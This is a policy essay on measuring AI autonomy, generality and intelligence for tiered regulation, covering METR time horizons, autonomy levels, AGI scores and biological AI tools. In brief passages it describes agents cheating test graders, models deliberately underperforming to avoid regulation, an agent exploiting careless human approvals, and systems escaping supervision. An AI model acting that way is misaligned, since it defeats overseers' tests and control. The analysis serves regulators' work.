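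A chip's records can prove how many operations it performed, and with more elaborate methods a developer could prove which code and data went into a training run. Neither proof shows whether an engineer used judgment in discarding nine other models, or whether the people who edited the training data changed it significantly. Outside estimates don't help much either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the computing capacity five leading developers use, but a company's total doesn't show which model each operation belongs to. Governments could avoid the problem by counting every trial and every AI-written dataset, regardless of what people had done with them. Companies would have less room for experiments under the same cap, but inspectors could check the total from the chips' records.

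## Attempts to measure autonomy, generality and intelligence

A chip can count its own operations, but nothing in a data center measures how autonomous, general or intelligent a system is, so regulators would have to rely on tests. Researchers have built several, mostly to track progress, and developers usually want their systems to score high. Under the three-property test, a high score would bring extra duties, so developers would want a low one. Most existing precautions guard against inflated scores, although a model can fail on purpose far more easily than it can fake an ability.

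### Time horizons

The best-known candidate measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times without help, and a program scored the results.

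Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%. By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) about 110 minutes.

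A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, the same formula makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter, so a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to three or four minutes. This is a long extrapolation, and they say their data cannot support confident estimates even at 95%. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might still reasonably prefer the 50% figure, because an attacker can keep trying.

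METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, but gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The curve needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes, and the current set has almost none that the best models usually fail.

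With so few long tasks, cheating can also change the result. An agent might satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file the testers forgot to hide. Suppose a model passes 16 of the 31 longest tasks and reviewers decide that four of the passes were dishonest. METR could defensibly let the passes stand, drop the four tasks, or count them as failures. The model's success rate on the longest tasks would then be 52%, 44% or 39% respectively, so it would be above 50% only if the passes stood.

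Values below 16 hours are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimates that errors in the human times could make the horizons of leading models about 30% too high, but cannot rule out an overestimate anywhere from 0% to 60%. For Opus 4.6, a 30% correction would give about 8.4 hours, and the full range of corrections would give 4.8 to 12 hours. A legal threshold of one working day would fall in the middle of that range. In a separate note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

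A developer could raise several objections in court:

- **Whose time counts.** On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer anywhere from 27 to 96 minutes. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, but a developer would argue for the maintainers'.
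- **Where the times came from.** For 29% of the tasks METR relies on an expert's value because it has no valid measurement, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
- **Which kind of work.** METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer as a person would. If that ratio held for a model with a 12-hour horizon in software, the developer could truthfully say that it manages only 7 to 18 minutes of such work.
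- **How realistic the tasks are.** *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program can score every METR task, and that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best on tasks of that kind. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives some guidance on where to set a threshold. They refitted METR's data on 26 models and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold at ten minutes would mean little, which leaves a usable range from about half an hour to 16 hours. The leading models have already passed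 the top of that range, and a threshold at a 40-hour working week would need a new set of tasks.

Someone would also have to keep those tasks secret. *How to game the METR plot* observed that only 14 tasks in METR's earlier set took between one and four hours, and that their topics were public, so a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A company that wanted a low score could instead train its model to give up early. That would be hard to detect, because OpenAI's o1 already failed most often by giving up too soon, in 16 of the 32 failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues examined.

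The more basic problem is that the time horizon does not measure autonomy. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) puts it, the horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended". Aguirre's auction bot works unattended all night but would fail all of METR's tasks.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which the developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They distinguish five levels by what the user still has to do.

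| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords or signs off on consequential actions when the agent asks |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

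They show how a developer could build all five versions with the same model and tools, for the same request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI). At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, the user sends the request and gets back a finished report. The auction bot would also be at level 5. The developer chooses how much autonomy, in this sense, an agent has, so even a very capable agent can have little.

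*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has already adopted the five levels to classify agents that companies build for their own use. It cites the industry's levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale. FLI's phrase "without significant human oversight" would probably put the legal line between levels 3 and 4, where the agent stops asking for the user's feedback on its plan.

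Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to show which side of the line an agent is on. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent new tools or moved it to a new environment, though minor changes could get a quicker review. This accounts for changes in an agent's autonomy better than a single test at release, but companies that update their agents every few weeks could have to apply constantly.

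The outside body would then run an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, a person gives it more help each round, starting with simple approvals, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

Under this procedure, an agent's measured autonomy again depends on its competence. Suppose two agents have identical designs, neither ever consults its user, and the pass mark is 80%. An agent that completes 85% of the tasks alone is at level 5, while one that completes 60% gets a lower level because it needed help to pass, even though its customers will supervise it just as little. The less competent agent then gets lighter regulation, and the regulator could change either agent's level by changing the pass mark.

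A developer could also lower an agent's level by adding an approval button. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever appears, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this. They also concede that a level 4 agent that needs only one click to start earning money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money unaided. That is a good reason not to put the legal line between those two levels.

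Inspecting the code takes less work. An inspector can check whether the software asks for confirmation before it acts, how many steps it can take in a row and which accounts it can use. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check but point out that it misses how people and agents interact in practice. For example, the code may contain an approval step that most customers switch off.

A regulator could measure autonomy from usage records by requiring companies to report how long agents run between human inputs, how often users interrupt them, and what share of approval requests users refuse. These figures would be hard to dispute because they describe what happened. But they exist only after release, which is too late for a decision about whether to license the agent, and they partly reflect how users behave. If users come to trust an agent and stop checking its work, its measured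 autonomy rises even though the software hasn't changed.

### Performance and breadth in "Levels of AGI"

Most later proposals for measuring generality and intelligence build on or respond to a grid from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated systems' performance against that of people with the relevant skill and classified the systems as narrow or general.

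| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

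A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise the rating. The "expert" row is therefore close to FLI's threshold for intelligence in a general system, but it uses a percentile instead of the vague idea of matching experts.

Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't supply a test, leaving open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, and hesitated to name a figure such as 90%. That is reasonable for researchers, but a regulator would need a number. Morris and colleagues also note that anyone can show a system is not general at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A company contesting its classification would surely present such tasks as evidence.

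Even the split between narrow and general is open to dispute. Morris and colleagues call AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, narrow. FLI calls its successor MuZero, which also learned video games, general. Neither source explains how much more than three board games a system must learn to count as general.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the grid, finds that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of abilities a test should cover, which is about as far as work on such a test had got more than two years after the grid.

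### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

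| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old, but the profile is still useful. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't retain what it learned from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers hide this weakness by letting models hold very long texts in working memory.

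The score's main attraction for a regulator is that its domains are fixed in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the score for this, since nobody can pass a system by choosing the domains where it does best. But it also notes that the score measures domain coverage and not transfer to unfamiliar conditions, which FLI's definition of generality requires. A developer could also cite the zero for long-term storage to argue that its model barely learns and so cannot be general. FLI would presumably reject this, because it already counts o3, which predates GPT-5, as general.

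The total score has drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that gets 90% for speed and nothing for long-term storage earns nine points from those two domains, and he doubts that a system that can't retain anything should be called generally intelligent. The arithmetic mean also lets strong domains make up for weak ones, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scores zero in at least one domain.

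Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also accept that different people may grade the same system differently, which is tolerable in a research paper but would invite lawsuits in a statute. They suggest rewording test questions to counter companies that train on them, but this would not stop a company that wants its system to fail.

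Regulators also cannot use the score to determine whether a system is intelligent in FLI's sense. Full marks require the proficiency of an accomplished, well-educated adult rather than a specialist, so expertise beyond that level, such as a world-class chemist's, does not raise the score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to create a pandemic or attack infrastructure could arrive before AGI.

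### Profiles of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AI agents separate ratings from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim to breaking a hard problem into many competing parts.

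| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as a language model that can operate a computer, because nobody helps it choose its moves. Aguirre, however, cites AlphaGo as his example of intelligence without autonomy or generality. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they differ on whether deciding alone inside a game counts as autonomy. If the legal threshold were a score of 3, counting it would move AlphaGo up a tier.

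AlphaGo also has the lowest score in the other three columns, although it beat the best human players. None of the four scales measures skill at a task on its own, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles couldn't replace a test for intelligence.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add efficacy, which FLI's count leaves out. To illustrate it, they compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. They score it by combining an agent's degree of control with its environment, so modest control over physical objects scores 3, the same as complete control over a simulation. They call the scores heuristics, and the ratings in the table are their own judgments, so a regulator would still have to design the tests.

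### Whether the properties are separate

Two properties can be separate ideas and still rise together, as height and weight do. Feng and colleagues show that autonomy is separate from capability, since a developer can build a cautious version of any agent. Morris and colleagues agree that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level a developer chooses. AlphaFold is strong evidence that competence doesn't require generality. For the count to work as intended, though, regulators also have to be able to measure each property separately.

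Long tasks make it difficult to measure autonomy separately from accuracy. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time but doesn't notice its mistakes. It finishes the job correctly about 13% of the time, so somebody has to supervise it. If the developer improves the success rate per step to 99.9%, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time and the supervisor can mostly leave it alone. The developer has only made the agent more accurate, but a test of long tasks would show a large gain in autonomy.

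Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. In 12 of its 31 failed attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Recovering from mistakes is part of doing a job well, and it also allows an agent to work alone.

Training also tends to raise several properties together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. They cite two studies which found that the abilities of various AI systems correlate strongly with the computation used in pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. Developers improve the general process rather than training a model separately for law, chemistry and planning, so most abilities improve together, though evidently not long-term memory.

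A system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence needs approval before training, not just registration. Suppose a company registers a larger model that it means to sell as a passive adviser. If the same training also makes the model good at long tasks, adding agent software to it may be trivial. The company would learn this only after training, when it should already have asked for approval.

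The three properties are still not redundant. Counting how many of them a system is strong in distinguishes narrow systems from general ones fairly well, and it gives developers a reason to keep some systems narrow. The count distinguishes much less well among general models. As these models improve, they are likely to become strong in generality and intelligence at about the same time, and after that their tier depends mostly on autonomy.

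Scores also describe the system that was tested, while the risk comes from the system a customer runs. METR measures a model's time horizon inside particular agent software, and other software could produce a longer or shorter horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an agent's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment even when the underlying model is the same. Permissions matter as much. If one company lets an agent read its invoices and another lets the same agent pay them, the agent's test scores are the same in both cases, but only the second company could lose money through the agent's payments.

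A regulator could respond by testing each model with the best tools a customer could reasonably add, which fits Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform". The resulting rating would reflect the worst case. That would be appropriate for an open-weight model but harsh on a hospital that runs the same model without tools, unless the hospital could get a separate, lower rating for its own system.

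### Three sample thresholds

A statute would need a threshold for each property. The three below are illustrations based on the measures above. Neither FLI nor Aguirre has proposed them.

| Property | The system is strong if it ... | A system on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | completes, without help, at least half of a secret set of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours | An agent that decides insurance claims unsupervised, at three minutes of human work each |
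| Generality | scores at least 50 on the ten-domain test | GPT-5 with its vision, hearing and speech removed |
| Intelligence | reaches the 90th percentile of practitioners at its best task or, if general, in at least 10 of 20 listed occupations | A general system at the 99th percentile in nine occupations and the 89th in the other eleven |

The claims agent might make thousands of decisions a day that nobody checks. FLI would probably call it autonomous because it takes consequential actions without oversight, but it fails the sample test because each decision is short. The regulator could add a second trigger for agents at Feng and colleagues' level 4 or above. This would cover the claims agent, but also the auction bot and much ordinary automation, unless the law also defined which actions are consequential. That definition would have to account for possible harm, as efficacy does.

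GPT-5 earned 4 points for vision and 6 for hearing and speech. Without those points, its total would be at most 47 and it would no longer count as general. It could still write contracts, debug software and answer questions about medicine as well as before. A developer could sell the text-only version to avoid a tier and let customers connect it to another company's speech software. Dropping those two domains from the test would close this loophole, but the regulator would be choosing domains to get the result it wanted, which the fixed list was supposed to prevent.

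The intelligence line produces the strangest result. The system in the table outperforms almost nine out of ten practitioners in every listed occupation, yet it misses the threshold by one occupation. Another system that reaches the 90th percentile in ten occupations and the 20th in the other ten counts as strong. An average across all 20 would rank these two more sensibly, but a developer could then offset a model's expert hacking skill by deliberately making it do poorly at bookkeeping.

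## Narrow systems: a protein predictor, a driverless taxi and a virology model

Most of these measurement problems don't arise with narrow systems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence and does nothing else, so a regulator can see that it lacks generality without a ten-domain test. This makes narrow systems a good check on the count itself, because if the count ranks them badly, better tests won't help.

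Three of the four systems scored in the table exist. The fourth is a hypothetical virology model that answers questions about viruses at an expert level and does nothing unless asked. The harms listed are rough judgments of the worst plausible outcome and don't come from FLI or Aguirre.

| System | Strong properties | Tier | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Generality and intelligence | RT-2 | Almost none |
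| Driverless taxi that matches expert drivers | Autonomy and intelligence | RT-2 | Many crashes at once after a faulty update |
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | RT-1 | Indirect help to somebody designing a harmful protein |
| Virology model | Intelligence | RT-1 | Help in starting an epidemic |

The count puts a games program in a higher tier than a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Ranking the systems by plausible harm would almost reverse that order.

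### Driverless taxis

The Future of Life Institute lists autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy and weak in generality. It doesn't rate their intelligence, which depends on whether they drive as well as expert humans. Waymo has published crash rates well below those of ordinary drivers, but ordinary drivers aren't experts. Neither version of the tiers specifies whether to compare the vehicles with a licensed adult, a professional taxi driver or someone even better.

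Wherever the line is, crossing it subjects a safer taxi to stricter rules. A taxi that drives slightly worse than the experts has one strong property and belongs in RT-1. If its engineers improve it until it matches them, it moves up to RT-2, and the company has to register it before training and quantify the risk of major harm. Greater competence adds a point to the count in both driving and virology, even though in driving it is most of what people mean by safety and in virology it makes a model useful to an attacker.

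The RT-2 duties at least suit a taxi, because its operator can base its risk estimate on driving records. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 million such miles, the upper bound is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the average for American drivers. No developer of a virology model has comparable records, and collecting them would mean exposing people to the risk being measured.

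In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre would leave driverless cars under the substantial regulation that vehicles already face and spare them the stricter liability. That seems reasonable, but it means that rules written specifically for vehicles would provide most of the oversight, and the tier would add little.

### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules. It built its own model of what each move would lead to and used that model to plan. FLI and Aguirre both cite it as an example of strong generality and strong intelligence.

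However, it is MuZero's training method that is general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go. FLI's definition of generality requires a system to perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, which no single MuZero network does. By that definition, each network is narrow and belongs in RT-1, unless the law is meant to rate training methods as well as systems. Aguirre's liability rules would probably also treat each network as narrow, since its developer trained it for one fixed task.

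The rating for autonomy is no clearer. Under FLI's definition, a system qualifies if it can handle many-step tasks without much oversight. A game of Go can take more than 200 moves, and MuZero chooses its moves without help. Read literally, FLI's definitions and examples together would make MuZero strong in all three properties and therefore an AGI, so DeepMind would have to prove that it would never resist being turned off. FLI obviously doesn't intend this. Aguirre's definition in Keep the Future Human refers instead to "real-world relevant" actions, which may exclude board games.

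The rating matters because MuZero is one of the few examples that FLI and Aguirre give, and a regulator would use those examples to interpret the definitions in harder cases.

### The virology model

The virology model has the same count as AlphaFold because both are narrow, passive and expert. They differ only in their field of expertise, which is not one of the three properties.

RT-1 imposes no duties before training, so a company or university could train the model and keep it on a server without telling any authority. Aguirre himself warns that regulators should expect even closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. If he is right, the model may already have spread by the time checks begin at release.

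It is hard to tell how dangerous such a model would be. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that AI could help supply that expertise, but experts still disagree about how worried to be, since no AI-enabled attack has happened.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a taxi fleet kills ten people a year, and an epidemic would kill five million. If the virology model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of the epidemic each year, it causes 50 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the taxis. If it adds a one in a million chance, it causes five, half as many as the taxis. No existing evidence could tell us which probability is right. A cautious regulator would still rank the virology model higher, because nobody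 can reverse an epidemic, whereas a taxi operator can learn from ten deaths and fix the software.

### Biological AI tools in 2025 and 2026

Many programs much like AlphaFold and the virology model already exist. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call AI-enabled biological tools "narrow but highly capable", which closely fits a system that is strong only in intelligence. Researchers use these tools to design proteins, drugs and vaccines, but some could also help someone do harm.

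The most discussed recent result is in genome design. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) covers a paper in *Science* by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, and his colleagues. They used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The models learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The researchers built 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural bacteriophage, so the method might lead to treatments for resistant infections.

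Biologists disagree about how new the designs are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and, given the first line, retells the poem in other words. *From prompts to genomes* says the designs show substantial evolutionary novelty, but warns that a plausible sequence may not be a workable genome.

On either view, the result is a long way from a dangerous virus. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model did badly on proteins from human viruses. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that biological models still have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

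Narrow tools can also be more capable than broad ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that broad biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, and that purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks. A regulator who counts how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system has would examine the broad model more closely, even though the narrow one may be better at the task that matters.

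RAND, an American research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rank the tools directly by risk. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, the researchers found 1,131 tools, picked 57 of the most advanced, and scored them on their potential for misuse and on how mature and available they were. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of these as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source.

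*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the researchers haven't published the names of the 57 tools. Outsiders therefore cannot check the ratings or say where AlphaFold would fall. But most of the 57 are presumably narrow, passive and expert. If so, the count would put most of the red tools in the same tier as most of the harmless ones.

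Few developers of biological tools take precautions of their own. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, including large general models that companies also sell for biology. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards. The general models raise both figures. Among the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest (fewer than 20 models). Universities made most of the models, and 23% had open weights.

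The open weights of these roughly 275 models are a problem for FLI's version of RT-1, which requires audits in every country where a model is used. If all of the models match human experts at their tasks, 190 countries would have to carry out about 52,000 audits in total, mostly of harmless research software. Aguirre's version would require far fewer because it bases the duty to audit on risk.

### Biological tools and the compute caps

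The caps don't help with biological tools because the tools need so little computation. Epoch AI found training estimates for only a small subset of the models, and these ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The consumer graphics card described earlier could in theory do 10¹⁷ operations in five minutes.

| Rule | Training compute | Compared with the largest biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
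| Aguirre's safe harbor from strict liability | Up to 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 times as much |
| Aguirre's threshold for reporting | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 times as much |
| 2023 US executive order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ FLOP | A tenth as much |

The models are also not on course to reach the caps soon. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that biological models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021, but development then slowed markedly.

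Lowering the thresholds would catch more tools but not necessarily the dangerous ones. Epoch AI concludes that the main limit on biological models is the amount and quality of data, and that computation may matter even less for misuse. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead says these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

### Exceptions by field

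Aguirre accepts part of this in the footnote that would probably move an expert virology system to a higher tier. He says that his scheme bases scrutiny on general capability, but that some especially risky uses should get more. He adds that the 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had some of this structure. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

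He doesn't specify which higher tier. RT-2 would require registration and a bound on the risk of major harm, which is roughly what the virology model needs. RT-3 is a poor fit because most of its requirements are meant for systems that act on their own. A kill switch isn't useful for a program that only answers questions, and it wouldn't work at all once people have downloaded the program. Robustness to malicious use would be relevant, but it is one of the hardest RT-3 requirements to prove.

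The best precaution for such a model may be to control who uses it, which neither table includes. NTI has published a framework for managed access, in which a developer rates a tool's risk, gives different users different levels of access, and checks that they have a legitimate purpose. OpenAI took a similar approach in April 2026, when it offered GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery, only to customers it had vetted.

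Defining an exception by field is also crude. An exception for "virology" could cover vaccine research, and perhaps AlphaFold when used on a viral protein. A law that covered every biological tool would treat the 29 that needed no immediate action in the RAND index like the 13 red ones. To separate them, officials would have to assess what each tool could help somebody do, and so apply a capability threshold.

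A narrow system expert in toxic chemistry or in breaking into computers raises the same concern and would justify an exception equally well. Each exception would again depend on a judgment about harm, and a few of them would be enough to determine the tier of nearly every dangerous narrow system. The count would still set a default for narrow systems that nobody had worried about, and it would still serve its main purpose of identifying systems strong in all three properties. But it would no longer be true that regulators can sort narrow systems without listing dangers.

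Exceptions have one practical advantage over the count. The developer of a narrow biological tool chooses the training data and so knows the tool's field before training starts, while the developer of a large general model may not discover what the model can do until after training. A law could require registration of any model trained on certain kinds of data about dangerous viruses, regardless of its size.

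### Thresholds on named dangerous capabilities

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies start from the harm, as FLI's own 2023 policy did. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and tests each new model for it. If the model has the capability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company applies safeguards it has already specified. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to create a dangerous new one.

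These thresholds led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put extra biological safeguards on models they released in 2025, because the companies could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Epoch AI reports that testing for dangerous biological capabilities has since become standard for leading language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

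Such a framework would rank the four systems more sensibly. The virology model would probably reach a biological threshold if it was as expert as its developer claimed. AlphaFold would be less likely to, since a protein's shape is only a small part of what a weapon-maker would need. MuZero and the taxi would reach no threshold, though vehicle regulators would still supervise the taxi. A passive model can reach such a threshold because the tests measure what a person could do with its help.

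The obvious weakness is that somebody has to think of each danger beforehand. Counting the properties avoids this problem for systems that have all three. Ways of losing control are particularly hard to list, because a system trying to escape supervision could use any method its developers had overlooked.

The tests are another weakness. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that an attacker would have to complete a long series of steps, and that researchers can hardly test the whole series, so they rely on "snapshots" of particular steps. A model could do well on all of these and still be little help to a real attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. For instance, language models have raised novices above experts on written biology tests but have helped them much less in the laboratory.

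Written tests are also becoming less informative. SecureBio, a non-profit that tracks the biological abilities of AI models, finds that leading models have surpassed human experts on its tests. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which are more dangerous. A company could treat them all as dangerous to be safe, but then the threshold would not distinguish between them.

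There is even less evidence about specialized biological tools. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalog can record a model's size, openness and safeguards, but that little published work directly measures the dangerous abilities of such models. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues recommend that experts assess these tools using the literature and interviews with people in the field. That would be quicker and safer than laboratory tests, and a regulator could do it for hundreds of tools. But the results would depend more on opinion, which a developer could challenge in court more easily than a measurement.

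Voluntary frameworks also bind only the companies that adopt them, and most biological tools come from universities. Even a legal duty would have limited effect on models that people can download and modify. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models, but notes that these provide little practical security if an equally capable open-weight model answers the same questions. Guerra's team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

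No rule for sorting AI systems is enough on its own. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures, of which only three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. Others include screening customers who order biological materials, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to an outbreak. Screening takes place when someone orders the materials to make a design, so it applies whichever tier the software was in. In a commentary published with the *Science* paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports the first serious bipartisan US bill to require this.

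Both the count and the capability thresholds also depend on a regulator being able to assess one system at a time. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to a combination of advanced AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each useful on its own. General agents can now plan work and run other software, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is mainly about the risks of agents using biological tools. Zakaria thinks connecting the two could make misuse easier. A tool that was hard to use when it was released could therefore become more dangerous because another company built a better agent, and if the tool's weights were open, nobody could withdraw it.

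## A general expert model before and after it becomes an agent

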